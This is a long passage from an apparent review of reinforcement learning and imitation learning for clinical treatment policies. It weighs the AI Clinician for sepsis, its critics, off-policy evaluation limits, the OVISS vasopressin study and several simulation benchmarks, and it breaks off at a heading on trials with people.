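In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate real limits from habits and preferences by comparing experts with different goals. Their algorithm groups the experts by their apparent goals, then looks for states that no expert enters. If some doctors favour fluids and others favour vasopressors, but none exceeds a certain dose, that dose is more likely to be a real limit than one doctor's preference.

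Shah and colleagues have so far tested this only on a small grid where travellers prefer grass or rocks and can't cross water. The algorithm found the water but also marked ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller happened to visit them. Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because forbidding something that no expert did can never make the records less likely. Suppose three treatments seem equally good and doctors use only two of them. Each recorded choice has a probability of one third if the third treatment is allowed and one half if it is forbidden. After 20 decisions, the records are about 3,300 times more likely if the third treatment is forbidden. Shah and colleagues therefore add a limit only if it improves the fit by more than a threshold.

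A very low reward for the third treatment would explain the same records equally well but, unlike a prohibition, could be outweighed if an unusual patient stood to benefit enough from the treatment. If doctors at a hospital always gave the full amount of fluid before starting a vasopressor, an algorithm could infer a ban on starting one earlier. The ARISE FLUIDS trial found no significant difference in survival between the two approaches, so the ban would remove a reasonable option from patients who might need it.

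## Learning from patient outcomes instead: the AI Clinician for sepsis

Outcome-based reinforcement learning evaluates a treatment by what happened to the patients who received it rather than by how common it was, so it doesn't turn a hospital's habits into rules. In the earlier example of a drug that most doctors start too late, the algorithm would compare survival after early and late starts and favour starting early, provided the two groups of patients were equally ill.

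This method doesn't require knowing what doctors want or how often they make mistakes. Inconsistent care even helps, because the method can't learn anything about a treatment that nobody tried. The learned policy can also combine different doctors' strengths, such as one doctor's skill with fluids on the first day and another's at withdrawing vasopressors on the third, even if no patient in the records had both doctors.

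In 2016, Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford, in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, applied this idea to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much heparin causes bleeding and too little allows clots to form, so doctors adjust the dose using a clotting test, the aPTT. Nemati and colleagues set a target of 60 to 100 seconds and used the reward

$$r_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{aPTT}_t-60)}}-\frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{aPTT}_t-100)}}-1$$

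The reward is almost 1 at 80 seconds, 0 at 60 and −0.99 at 55, so a near miss scores about as badly as a dangerous result. They trained a form of Q-learning with six dose levels, using up to 48 hours of data per patient from a group of 4,470 in MIMIC-II. Test patients whose doses were closest to the model's had the highest rewards. However, in the one patient they plot, the model's recommendation settles at the average dose. The patients whose doses were close to the model's may therefore have had high rewards partly because an ordinary dose works for them.

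### How the AI Clinician learned

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used survival as the reward. They trained the policy on 80% of 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III.

1. Describe each four-hour window with 48 variables, and cluster the windows into 750 patient states. Add two final states, death and discharge.
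2. Sort doses into the usual grid of 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations.
3. Count how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, and leave out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. Set the reward at +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between and a discount rate of 0.99.
5. Start from a random policy, calculate the expected reward from each state, switch every state to its best treatment, and repeat until no switch helps.

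Suppose one treatment leads straight to survival in 80% of patients and another in 90%. The first is worth $80-20=60$ and the second $90-10=80$, so step 5 picks the second.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer aiming for survival. They built 500 versions of the model from different samples and clusterings and chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive-care units, using death in hospital as the outcome.

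The AI Clinician's estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest in patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

The estimated benefit is suspiciously large. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 implies that about 8% of patients die, while the actual rate in those units was 16.4%. With discounting over a stay of 14 windows, about the average in MIMIC-III, the implied death rate falls below 2%. Komorowski and colleagues note that new treatments had failed to lower sepsis mortality for 10 to 15 years, so it would be extraordinary if adjusting the doses of two old ones halved it.

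### Why matching the model went with survival

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched is weak evidence, for the same reason as Smart Imitator's V-shaped curves. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for random treatment and no treatment, because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal co-authored both that critique and the AI Clinician paper, which came out five months later.

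The AI Clinician's curves also used the average gap between actual and recommended doses over a patient's stay. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

The value of 84.5 comes from reweighting patients, and a patient's weight can fall to zero if the doctors depart from the policy even once. Gottesman and colleagues tested a similar sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

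To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the AI Clinician would give its recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 otherwise. Every patient then has some weight, but this hardly changes which patients determine the estimate. A single treatment that differs from the recommendation still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, since $0.99/(0.01/24)=2{,}376$. The result also depended on how they modelled the doctors. When they repeated the estimate with 500 different models of the doctors' policy, the AI Clinician was clearly ahead in 66.4% of them.

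### The policy of giving no drugs

The best-known critique is *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), including Nemati of the heparin study. They noticed that in the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimate for this policy excludes everyone who received either drug, so it covers only the healthiest patients. This is correct, but it also shows that the method they used to score the AI Clinician can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' own. They add that if the bias towards untreated patients were strong, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

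That is a reasonable defence against the simplest form of the criticism. However, most of the vasopressor doses the AI Clinician recommends are low, under 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Patients on low doses are probably healthier than patients on high doses in the same state, so the bias could favour a low dose without favouring no dose at all.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the model, using hourly windows and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both drugs. They show one patient whose blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while their model recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. They also point out that the patient's real doctors tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little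 or no increase in vasopressor, probably for reasons missing from the record.

The method weights patients only by how well their treatment matched the model's recommendations, so a patient who received every recommended treatment and died counts fully against the policy. Jeter and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it gives most weight to patients who matched and did well. The difficulty is that very few patients match, and those who do are unusual.

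### Rare treatments can look too good

The AI Clinician uses 750 states and 25 treatments, so it has to evaluate 18,750 combinations. The training data contain roughly 197,000 windows, an average of about ten per combination, but most of these windows involve the treatments doctors choose most often.

Suppose every treatment in some state gives patients an 80% chance of survival, and doctors gave the usual treatment to 500 patients and each of five unusual ones to five patients. The usual treatment will show a survival rate close to 80%. But the chance that all five patients on a given unusual treatment survive is $0.8^5=33\%$, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the five unusual treatments is 86%. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest observed survival rate will therefore usually recommend an unusual treatment that is no better than the others. Excluding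 transitions seen fewer than five times doesn't prevent this.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues say that the AI Clinician doesn't recommend treatments that doctors almost never used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% had.

They also checked the transition counts by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The fit is good, but it tests the model on the treatments for which it has the most data. It doesn't show whether the model is right when treatment differs from what doctors usually chose.

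Severity of illness can also make rare treatments look good. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients received aggressive treatment and many died, so the algorithm chose an option that doctors had hardly tried. In another experiment, the only decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and the algorithm recommended ventilation far too often. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The problem disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

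The recommendations can also depend on technical choices unrelated to medicine. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% when there were 200 states. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* describes similar instability in the type of algorithm behind D3QN, one of the baselines for Smart Imitator. Changing the reward, window length, input variables or random seed could significantly alter the learned sepsis policy.

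### Survival or blood pressure?

A reward for survival comes once, after as many as 18 treatment decisions, so it gives little information about which ones helped. Jeter and colleagues argue that ignoring short-term signs also stops the model from learning how vasopressor doses relate to blood pressure. Averaging measurements over four-hour windows makes this relationship even harder to learn. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one window, the average may look normal, and the model could learn to give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure.

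Komorowski and colleagues concede that a four-hour time step is coarse, but they defend basing the reward on survival, which they say is what matters to patients. Like McMullan and Silversides, they cite trials in which better short-term measurements did not mean better survival. They add that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy.

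A compromise is to reward both, but someone has to decide how much each counts. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much this choice matters for ventilator settings, using 1,118 intensive-care admissions of patients with COVID-19. They trained policies with six weightings of short-term and final rewards, then scored each policy under the other five. Of the 17,182 policies that initially scored well, 44% did poorly when the weights changed. A policy that passes this test depends less on one researcher's choice of weights, although all the scores still come from old records.

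### Staying close to what clinicians do

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors often used, and policies that don't differ much from the doctors' own. The aim is then more modest: to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". This restriction also makes off-policy evaluation more reliable, because more patients were treated as the policy recommends.

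The AI Clinician does this by leaving out the rarest transitions. The drug-combination study in the 2020 review by Liu and colleagues trains its policy both to improve survival and to stay as close as possible to what doctors prescribed. Roggeveen and colleagues instead limit how fast treatment can change, so for a patient on a ventilator, the policy may move the pressure or oxygen setting by only one level at a time. This prevents sudden jumps, but a series of small steps could still lead to an extreme setting.

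*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) selected a model with a Kullback–Leibler term, a common way to keep a policy close to the doctors'. The model's estimated return was 9.18 by reweighting, compared with 8.60 for the doctors, and two other methods also put it slightly ahead. Modest gains like these are easier to believe than the AI Clinician's, but the closer a policy stays to the doctors', the less it can correct a mistake they all make.

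### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, narrowed the problem to the single decision of when to start vasopressin. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin as a second vasopressor, but no trial has established when they should. The model decides every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

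The study, known as OVISS, trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The reward combines survival with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
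| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that point | 9 | 7 |

When a doctor's decision matched the model's, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician's dose curves because Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were as their condition changed. The data still lacked important facts, such as where the infection was and when doctors controlled its source.

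They calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if patients with it were 1.46 times as likely both to receive treatment that matched the model's and to survive. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would make the result statistically non-significant. Early control of the infection could plausibly have an effect of that size.

The finding was also sensitive to the model's design. It was no longer significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour windows, gave every part of the reward equal weight or lowered the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.95. The reward may favour vasopressin, since the drug raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, both of which are rewarded. This could partly explain why the model recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone.

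Clinicians have been cautious about the result. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line's review, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues agree that the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to introduce the rule in clinical settings.

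### Moving a model to another hospital

When Kalimouttou and colleagues applied the vasopressin model to the three outside datasets, it recommended the drug for 87% to 89% of patients in each, although doctors had used it in about half the patients in one dataset and a fifth in another. Consistent advice is useful only if it is right, and hospitals whose use of the drug differs this much would be a good place to test that.

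Poor records are a more basic obstacle. Komorowski and colleagues had to exclude 331 of the 459 intensive-care units in their second database because the data on fluids or vasopressors were too sparse. They found more than 10,000 free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions alone. The AI Clinician's results therefore apply to units that keep good records, and a hospital that wants to use it may not have records of that quality.

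Emergency departments are a harder case because clinicians there make many crucial decisions about sepsis before much data exists. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, 2025) examined whether the AI Clinician could be useful at this earlier stage.

### What physicians did with a model's advice

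A model of this kind would advise a doctor, who could ignore the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice on 228 US critical-care physicians, using written cases based on real patients in MIMIC-IV.

Their model learns from outcomes but doesn't use reinforcement learning. It finds the 100 most similar patient windows in the records, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. If only a few of those patients received a treatment, its death rate can look low by chance, as in the example of the five unusual treatments.

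On 6,928 patients left out of training, the model's estimated value was significantly higher than the doctors'. But the advantage disappeared in the patients for whom a doctor would most want advice, namely those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those for whom very different treatments seemed reasonable.

The experiment therefore used six complex cases. Five experienced specialists had rated every treatment option in advance, without seeing the model's advice. Each physician was randomly assigned one type of advice and also decided one case without advice.

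| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the model's advice alone would have. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring option, for example by accepting the fluid dose but changing the vasopressor. Some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. However, their advantage over physicians without advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and they were about as likely to adopt a poor recommendation as a good one.

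Because the cases were written descriptions, the experiment couldn't measure whether any patient would have lived longer. The standard was the specialists' opinion, so if the model had found a better treatment that specialists wrongly distrust, it would have counted as a mistake.

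## Whether copying clinicians is safer than learning from outcomes

One policy can be safer than another because it recommends fewer treatments outside normal practice, because it does better in the worst cases, or because fewer of its patients die or come to harm. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Before the trial of thigh-length stockings, a policy that prescribed them after every stroke would have stayed well within normal practice, but it would have caused adverse events and prevented few if any clots. An insulin policy could keep average blood glucose close to its target and still let a few patients' glucose fall dangerously low.

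Imitation's clearest advantage is that it is more likely to stay within normal practice, but it isn't guaranteed to. Islam describes one patient with sepsis for whom CCHAL, an imitation method, recommended the first treatment 65 minutes after arrival, while the doctor first treated the patient after 486 minutes. Islam sees the recommendation as a prompt response to early warning signs. It may be, but nobody knows whether treatment seven hours earlier would have helped.

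### The case for copying

Outcome-based learning can favour a rare treatment because the few patients who received it happened to do well. A policy that copies doctors will rarely recommend such a treatment, because doctors rarely gave it.

Imitation also has more data to learn from when patients are few. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 78 children in Dallas. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) is heart-lung support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The records averaged 215 hours per child, so an imitation method has nearly 17,000 hourly examples, while a method that learned from survival would have 78 outcomes. However, hours from the same child resemble one another.

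The researchers described each hour with 48 numbers and trained three models to predict what clinicians would do next. They tested the models on each child in turn, after training on the other 77. TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many artificial tables of data, performed best and gave the most reliable probabilities.

However, the records don't list the clinicians' adjustments. The researchers inferred them from hourly changes in four measurements, and counted a change as a decision if it was larger than these thresholds:

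| Measurement | Change counted as a decision |
|---|---|
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | more than 25 mmHg |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | more than 5 mmHg |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | more than 5% |
| Oxygen concentration in the gas supplied | more than 10% |

Clinicians directly set only the last of these. If a child's lungs suddenly get worse and oxygen saturation drops from 95% to 85%, the drop is labelled as a clinician's decision to lower it. A model that predicts the drop is scored as imitating clinicians correctly, even though its prediction would be dangerous as advice. Unusually high readings also tend to fall by the next hour without any treatment, which makes some of these "decisions" easy to predict. The study compares the models only by agreement with the inferred decisions, so it provides no evidence about whether children would do better.

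### The case against copying

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that imitation alone can't solve the problem of choosing a treatment, because its objective doesn't include the patient's interests. He imagines a medical community that prescribes statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A policy trained to copy these doctors would not take into account whether patients later had heart attacks. Nor would copying doctors who don't know how to treat a disease produce a policy that can treat it.

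Weisenthal still sees some value in imitation, since departing from standard practice can cause problems of its own. One way to combine it with the patient's interests is to choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\lambda\,d(\pi,\hat\pi)$$

where $U$ is the patient's utility (how good the result is for that patient), $\hat\pi$ is the policy that imitates clinicians, and $d$ measures the distance between the two policies. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a departure from the clinicians costs. At $\lambda=0$ only outcomes matter, and when $\lambda$ is very large the policy simply copies.

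For example, suppose clinicians give treatment A to 25% of similar patients and treatment B to 75%, and A appears from the records to raise survival by five percentage points. If $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy gives A to 27% of patients when $\lambda=0.5$, 48% when $\lambda=0.05$ and 98% when $\lambda=0.01$. The last policy saves the most lives if the gain is real, but if the gain appears only because healthier patients received A, it gives almost everyone a treatment that may be worse.

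Weisenthal acknowledges that choosing $\lambda$ is difficult, but points out that doctors do so implicitly whenever they weigh their own judgement against what their colleagues do. If most doctors would prescribe a statin, but one withholds it because the patient wants to avoid side effects whatever the consequences, that doctor has in effect set $\lambda$ to zero.

### Why hospital records seldom settle the question

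Old records work well for evaluating a policy that copies clinicians exactly, because every patient has an importance weight of one and the estimated survival rate equals the recorded rate. The records are much less useful for evaluating a policy that often departs from the clinicians' choices.

Consider a policy that always picks one treatment in each state, and assume that clinicians have a 25% chance of picking the same one at each step. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy for 12 steps, or two days of four-hour windows, is

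$$0.25^{12}\approx\frac{1}{17{,}000{,}000}$$

Even in a database as large as MIMIC-III, the expected number of patients whose treatment matches the policy at every step is about 0.003. For 1% of patients to match, clinicians would have to agree with the policy at 68% of steps.

Patient records can show that copying clinicians would give about the same results as the clinicians had, but they usually can't show whether a different policy would be better or worse. If too few patients in the records were treated as a policy recommends, its effects are unknown. That is a good reason not to use the policy on patients without further tests, but it isn't evidence that the policy is dangerous.

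Other forms of off-policy evaluation don't need complete matches. Fitted Q-evaluation, for example, trains a model on the records to predict a policy's total reward. But the model's predictions are still guesses for treatments that doctors rarely gave. In 2024, Luo and colleagues called for a critical re-examination of reinforcement learning for treatment policies, and later researchers cite their paper among the evidence that evaluation from old records is fragile. The disputes over the AI Clinician and the conflicting columns in Smart Imitator's tables are examples of this fragility.

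### What a benchmark assumes about rare treatments

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark turns MIMIC-III into a fixed simulation with 713 patient states and 25 treatments, in which anyone can calculate exactly how many simulated patients survive under any policy. But the records contain enough cases to estimate what happens for only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, so the results of the other 15,587 have to be assumed.

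Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examine the effect of this invention in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* By default, ICU-Sepsis uses the mean rule, which assumes that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common treatments in the same state. A treatment is common if doctors gave it more than 20 times in that state. The software also offers a terminate rule, under which every patient who receives a rare treatment dies.

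Neither rule is realistic, but Alif and colleagues prove that together they can set limits on the true survival rate. The terminate rule gives a lower limit because no outcome is worse than certain death. The mean rule gives an upper limit if rare treatments are no better than the average common treatment. Without this assumption, the upper limit is the lower limit plus the chance that a patient receives at least one rare treatment, because in the best case all of those patients survive.

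| Policy | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | Survival if they are average | Highest possible survival | Chance of receiving a rare treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| BCQ, limited to common treatments | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 0% |
| BCQ, without this limit | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% | 13.3% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% | 47.6% |
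| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% | 98.9% |

BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) is an outcome-based method that tries to avoid treatments that are rare in the data. The clinicians' row shows what a perfect copy of them would achieve. Almost half of the simulated patients in that row receive a rare treatment at some point, because the small chance of one at each decision adds up over a stay. The usual argument that imitation stays where there is data is therefore only partly right, since a copy that reproduces all the variety in clinicians' choices also reproduces choices whose effects can't be learned from the records.

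Under the mean rule, random treatment is nearly as good as the clinicians' treatment. The benchmark assumes that unfamiliar treatments are about as good as familiar ones, so it can't show the danger that imitation is supposed to prevent, and it gives no advantage to methods that avoid unfamiliar treatments. Any policy would score the same if it replaced each rare treatment with a random choice among the common ones.

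Alif and colleagues certify that one policy beats another only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. They trained 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets and compared them in pairs. Among pairs in which at least one policy sometimes used rare treatments, they could certify a winner in only 6.6% without assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit, and in 46.3% with that assumption. However, half of the certifications that depend on this assumption no longer hold if rare treatments have just 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit.

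BCQ restricted to common treatments is certified to beat the clinicians on survival, by 80.3% to 78.2%, if rare treatments have no hidden benefit. The result would reverse if the clinicians' rare treatments raised their patients' overall survival by more than 2.2 percentage points. This could happen if doctors choose an unusual treatment because they know something the chart omits.

Comparing BCQ with a more cautious copy of the clinicians removes this doubt. A copy that replaced each of their rare treatments with a random common one would have a survival rate of 78.2%, regardless of how well the rare treatments work. BCQ would still beat it by about two percentage points, and this comparison requires no assumption about hidden benefit. So within the benchmark, learning from outcomes among familiar treatments does slightly better than copying.

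The implications for patients are less clear. Choosing at random among common treatments gives 78.0% survival in the benchmark, 0.2 percentage points below the clinicians' rate. Either the clinicians' choices among these treatments hardly matter, or the benchmark omits the information that made those choices sensible. The second explanation seems more likely because the patient states leave out so much.

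Alif and colleagues also tested their method on a sepsis simulator whose rules they knew. When they used the true effects of common treatments, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. A real benchmark must estimate those effects from hospital records, and when they did this with simulated records, 10.6% were wrong. In one test, the error rate rose from 7.5% to 43.7% when the benchmark had no data on whether patients had diabetes. Statistically valid limits on the estimation error were too wide to certify any comparison.

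They recommend that benchmarks report an interval for every policy and list the treatments that have enough data. This would stop researchers from presenting a benchmark's unreliable estimates for rare treatments as findings. It can't correct for a missing diagnosis or a poor estimate of the effects of common treatments.

### When should learning from outcomes do better?

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods in theory and in experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed records without new trials, can do significantly better than cloning when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. In some environments, this is true even when all the data come from experts.

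They also show that a policy trained on sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can do better than a clone trained on expert data, especially in long tasks. One intuitive reason is that experts rarely make the mistakes a learner needs to recover from. If every recorded doctor gives the right dose of insulin, the data contain few examples of what to do after a patient receives too much.

Hospital data seem to fit these conditions, since survival is a single reward at the end of many decisions and doctors' choices vary. But that variation is only partly noise, because doctors also act on information that the dataset leaves out, whereas an Atari player's choices depend mostly on a screen that the learner can also see.

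Some noise is also easy to remove without outcome data. If doctors choose the right treatment 90% of the time and otherwise slip at random, a clone that always takes their most common choice will be right every time. Outcome data are needed when the most common choice is wrong, which is also when learning from them would help patients most.

### A simulated trial of insulin dosing

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of cloning and outcome-based learning. They used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before some human trials. Their version has 30 virtual patients, with ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. They trained on 18 patients, used six to decide when to stop training,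 and tested on the remaining six.

Frost and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning policy in place of a doctor. They stopped training it at about 70–80% of its best performance, so that it would be competent but leave room for improvement. The policy set the insulin infusion rate at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and they recorded 10 million transitions.

Frost and colleagues then trained behaviour cloning and two outcome-based methods on this record. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of treatments that are missing from the data, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating their value. The reward was highest when blood glucose was in or near its normal range. If glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL, the simulation ended early with a penalty of 10,000; otherwise it lasted 48 hours. They trained every method 50 times and tested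 each version 30 times on each of the six test patients.

With the original timing of decisions, both outcome-based methods did substantially better than the virtual doctor. Simulations ended early with extreme glucose more often under cloning than under either outcome-based method. When the researchers first averaged the data into two-hour or four-hour windows, nearly every simulation with a cloned policy ended this way. In this trial, copying was less safe in the worst cases, even though the doctor it copied was competent.

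Several features of the task could explain this. Insulin doses are continuous, and theory predicts that a clone's errors can then grow quickly from one decision to the next. A typical 48-hour simulation has about 44 decisions. Cloning also treats an overdose of a given size as equally bad in training whether the patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL or 75 mg/dL, although it is far more dangerous at 75. The outcome-based methods learn this difference from the penalty.

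The trial favoured learning from outcomes in other ways. The virtual doctor had no private knowledge about the patient, the reward came every ten minutes and there was plenty of data. A hospital that wanted to learn from a few thousand deaths would have none of these advantages. CQL and IQL stay close to the recorded treatments, so their success isn't evidence that learning from outcomes works without that restriction.

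### How averaging over time hides danger

Frost and colleagues designed the trial mainly to test the practice of sorting hospital data into regular time windows. The outcome-based methods lost their advantage when trained on two-hour windows. With four-hour windows, which most sepsis studies use, all three methods did worse than the virtual doctor, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original timing.

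Averaging data over time windows can make an effect appear to come before its cause. If a patient's glucose is high at 1:30 and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:44, a four-hour window starting at midnight contains both events. To avoid using information from the future, researchers often describe the patient with data from the previous window. The dataset then shows the insulin increase before the high glucose.

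This happens often in real data. Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 patients in MIMIC-IV who received insulin infusions. When high glucose led to more insulin, the increase typically came 14 minutes later. Even with one-hour windows, more than 70% of glucose readings and the responses paired with them fell in the same window and so appeared in the wrong order. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

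Evaluating the policies on the same averaged records didn't reveal the damage. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that the outcome-based policies would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the virtual doctor, but they did no better or did worse. Its predictions were fairly accurate on the original data. A researcher with only the averaged records would have concluded that learning from outcomes was much better than copying the doctor, and might have used the estimate to justify a trial on patients.

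The test has only six patients. Frost and colleagues chose the intervals between decisions at random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulation tracks few measurements, so averaging may lose a larger share of the useful information than it would in intensive care.

### Two benchmarks with different demonstrators

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-III to build a sepsis simulator that lets a policy choose both the treatment and when to give it. For each patient they trained a neural network, guided by simplified equations of physiology, to predict how that patient's condition would change. Their main comparison of policies learned from fixed data uses ten test patients. The table gives the average SOFA score after 96 hours, where lower is better, and the share of time that lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L.

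| Policy | Final SOFA score | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that produced the data | 5.16 | 100% |
| Guarded CQL, trained for each patient | 5.82 | 99.9% |
| Guarded CQL, one policy for everyone | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| DQN, trained for each patient | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| DQN, one policy for everyone | 9.34 | 78.8% |

DQN (deep Q-network) is ordinary deep Q-learning, with no protection against treatments that are missing from the data. Guarded CQL adds that protection and did better than DQN, both with separate policies and with a single one. This supports staying close to recorded treatment.

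The comparison did not include clinicians or test cloning. But a perfect clone would reproduce the policy that produced the data, and none of the policies that learned from those data matched it. Copying would therefore have been the better choice here, if the clone was accurate. However, the copied policy would have been unusually good because it had learned by trial and error on a simulator of each individual patient, which no hospital doctor can do before treating a patient.

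In a second version of MedGym for low blood pressure, guarded CQL trained for each patient kept mean blood pressure at 65 mmHg or above for 86.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the corresponding policy trained by trial and error. With ten patients and wide variation between them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both versions also depend on how well the simulator predicts the effects of treatments a patient never received. Each patient's model learns only from that patient's record. If the record contains only high vasopressor doses, the predicted effect of a low dose comes from the simplified equations and the network's extrapolation.

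EpiCare, a benchmark that Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick introduced in 2024, avoids this by using made-up diseases as well as made-up patients. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses eight EpiCare environments, each with its own disease states and symptoms. Treatment changes how the disease progresses and can lead to remission or an adverse event. According to *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies choose among 16 treatments, gain 64 points for remission, and lose 64 for an adverse event and 1 to 4 for treatment costs.

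In those eight environments, the data come from a standard-of-care policy that stands in for the clinicians. The policy starts with the average reward of each treatment and updates a treatment's value after using it. As described, it keeps a single value per treatment across all disease states. A learner that used symptoms to tell those states apart could therefore improve on the policy, which a perfect clone could not do.

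EpiCare and MedGym use very different demonstrators. MedGym's had already practised on the simulated patient, so departing from it could gain little, while EpiCare's follows a simple rule with obvious room for improvement. Whether copying beats learning from outcomes in a simulation depends a great deal on how good the researchers make the simulated doctor. Applying the result to a hospital would require knowing how good its doctors are, which was the difficulty in the first place.

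### Trials with people

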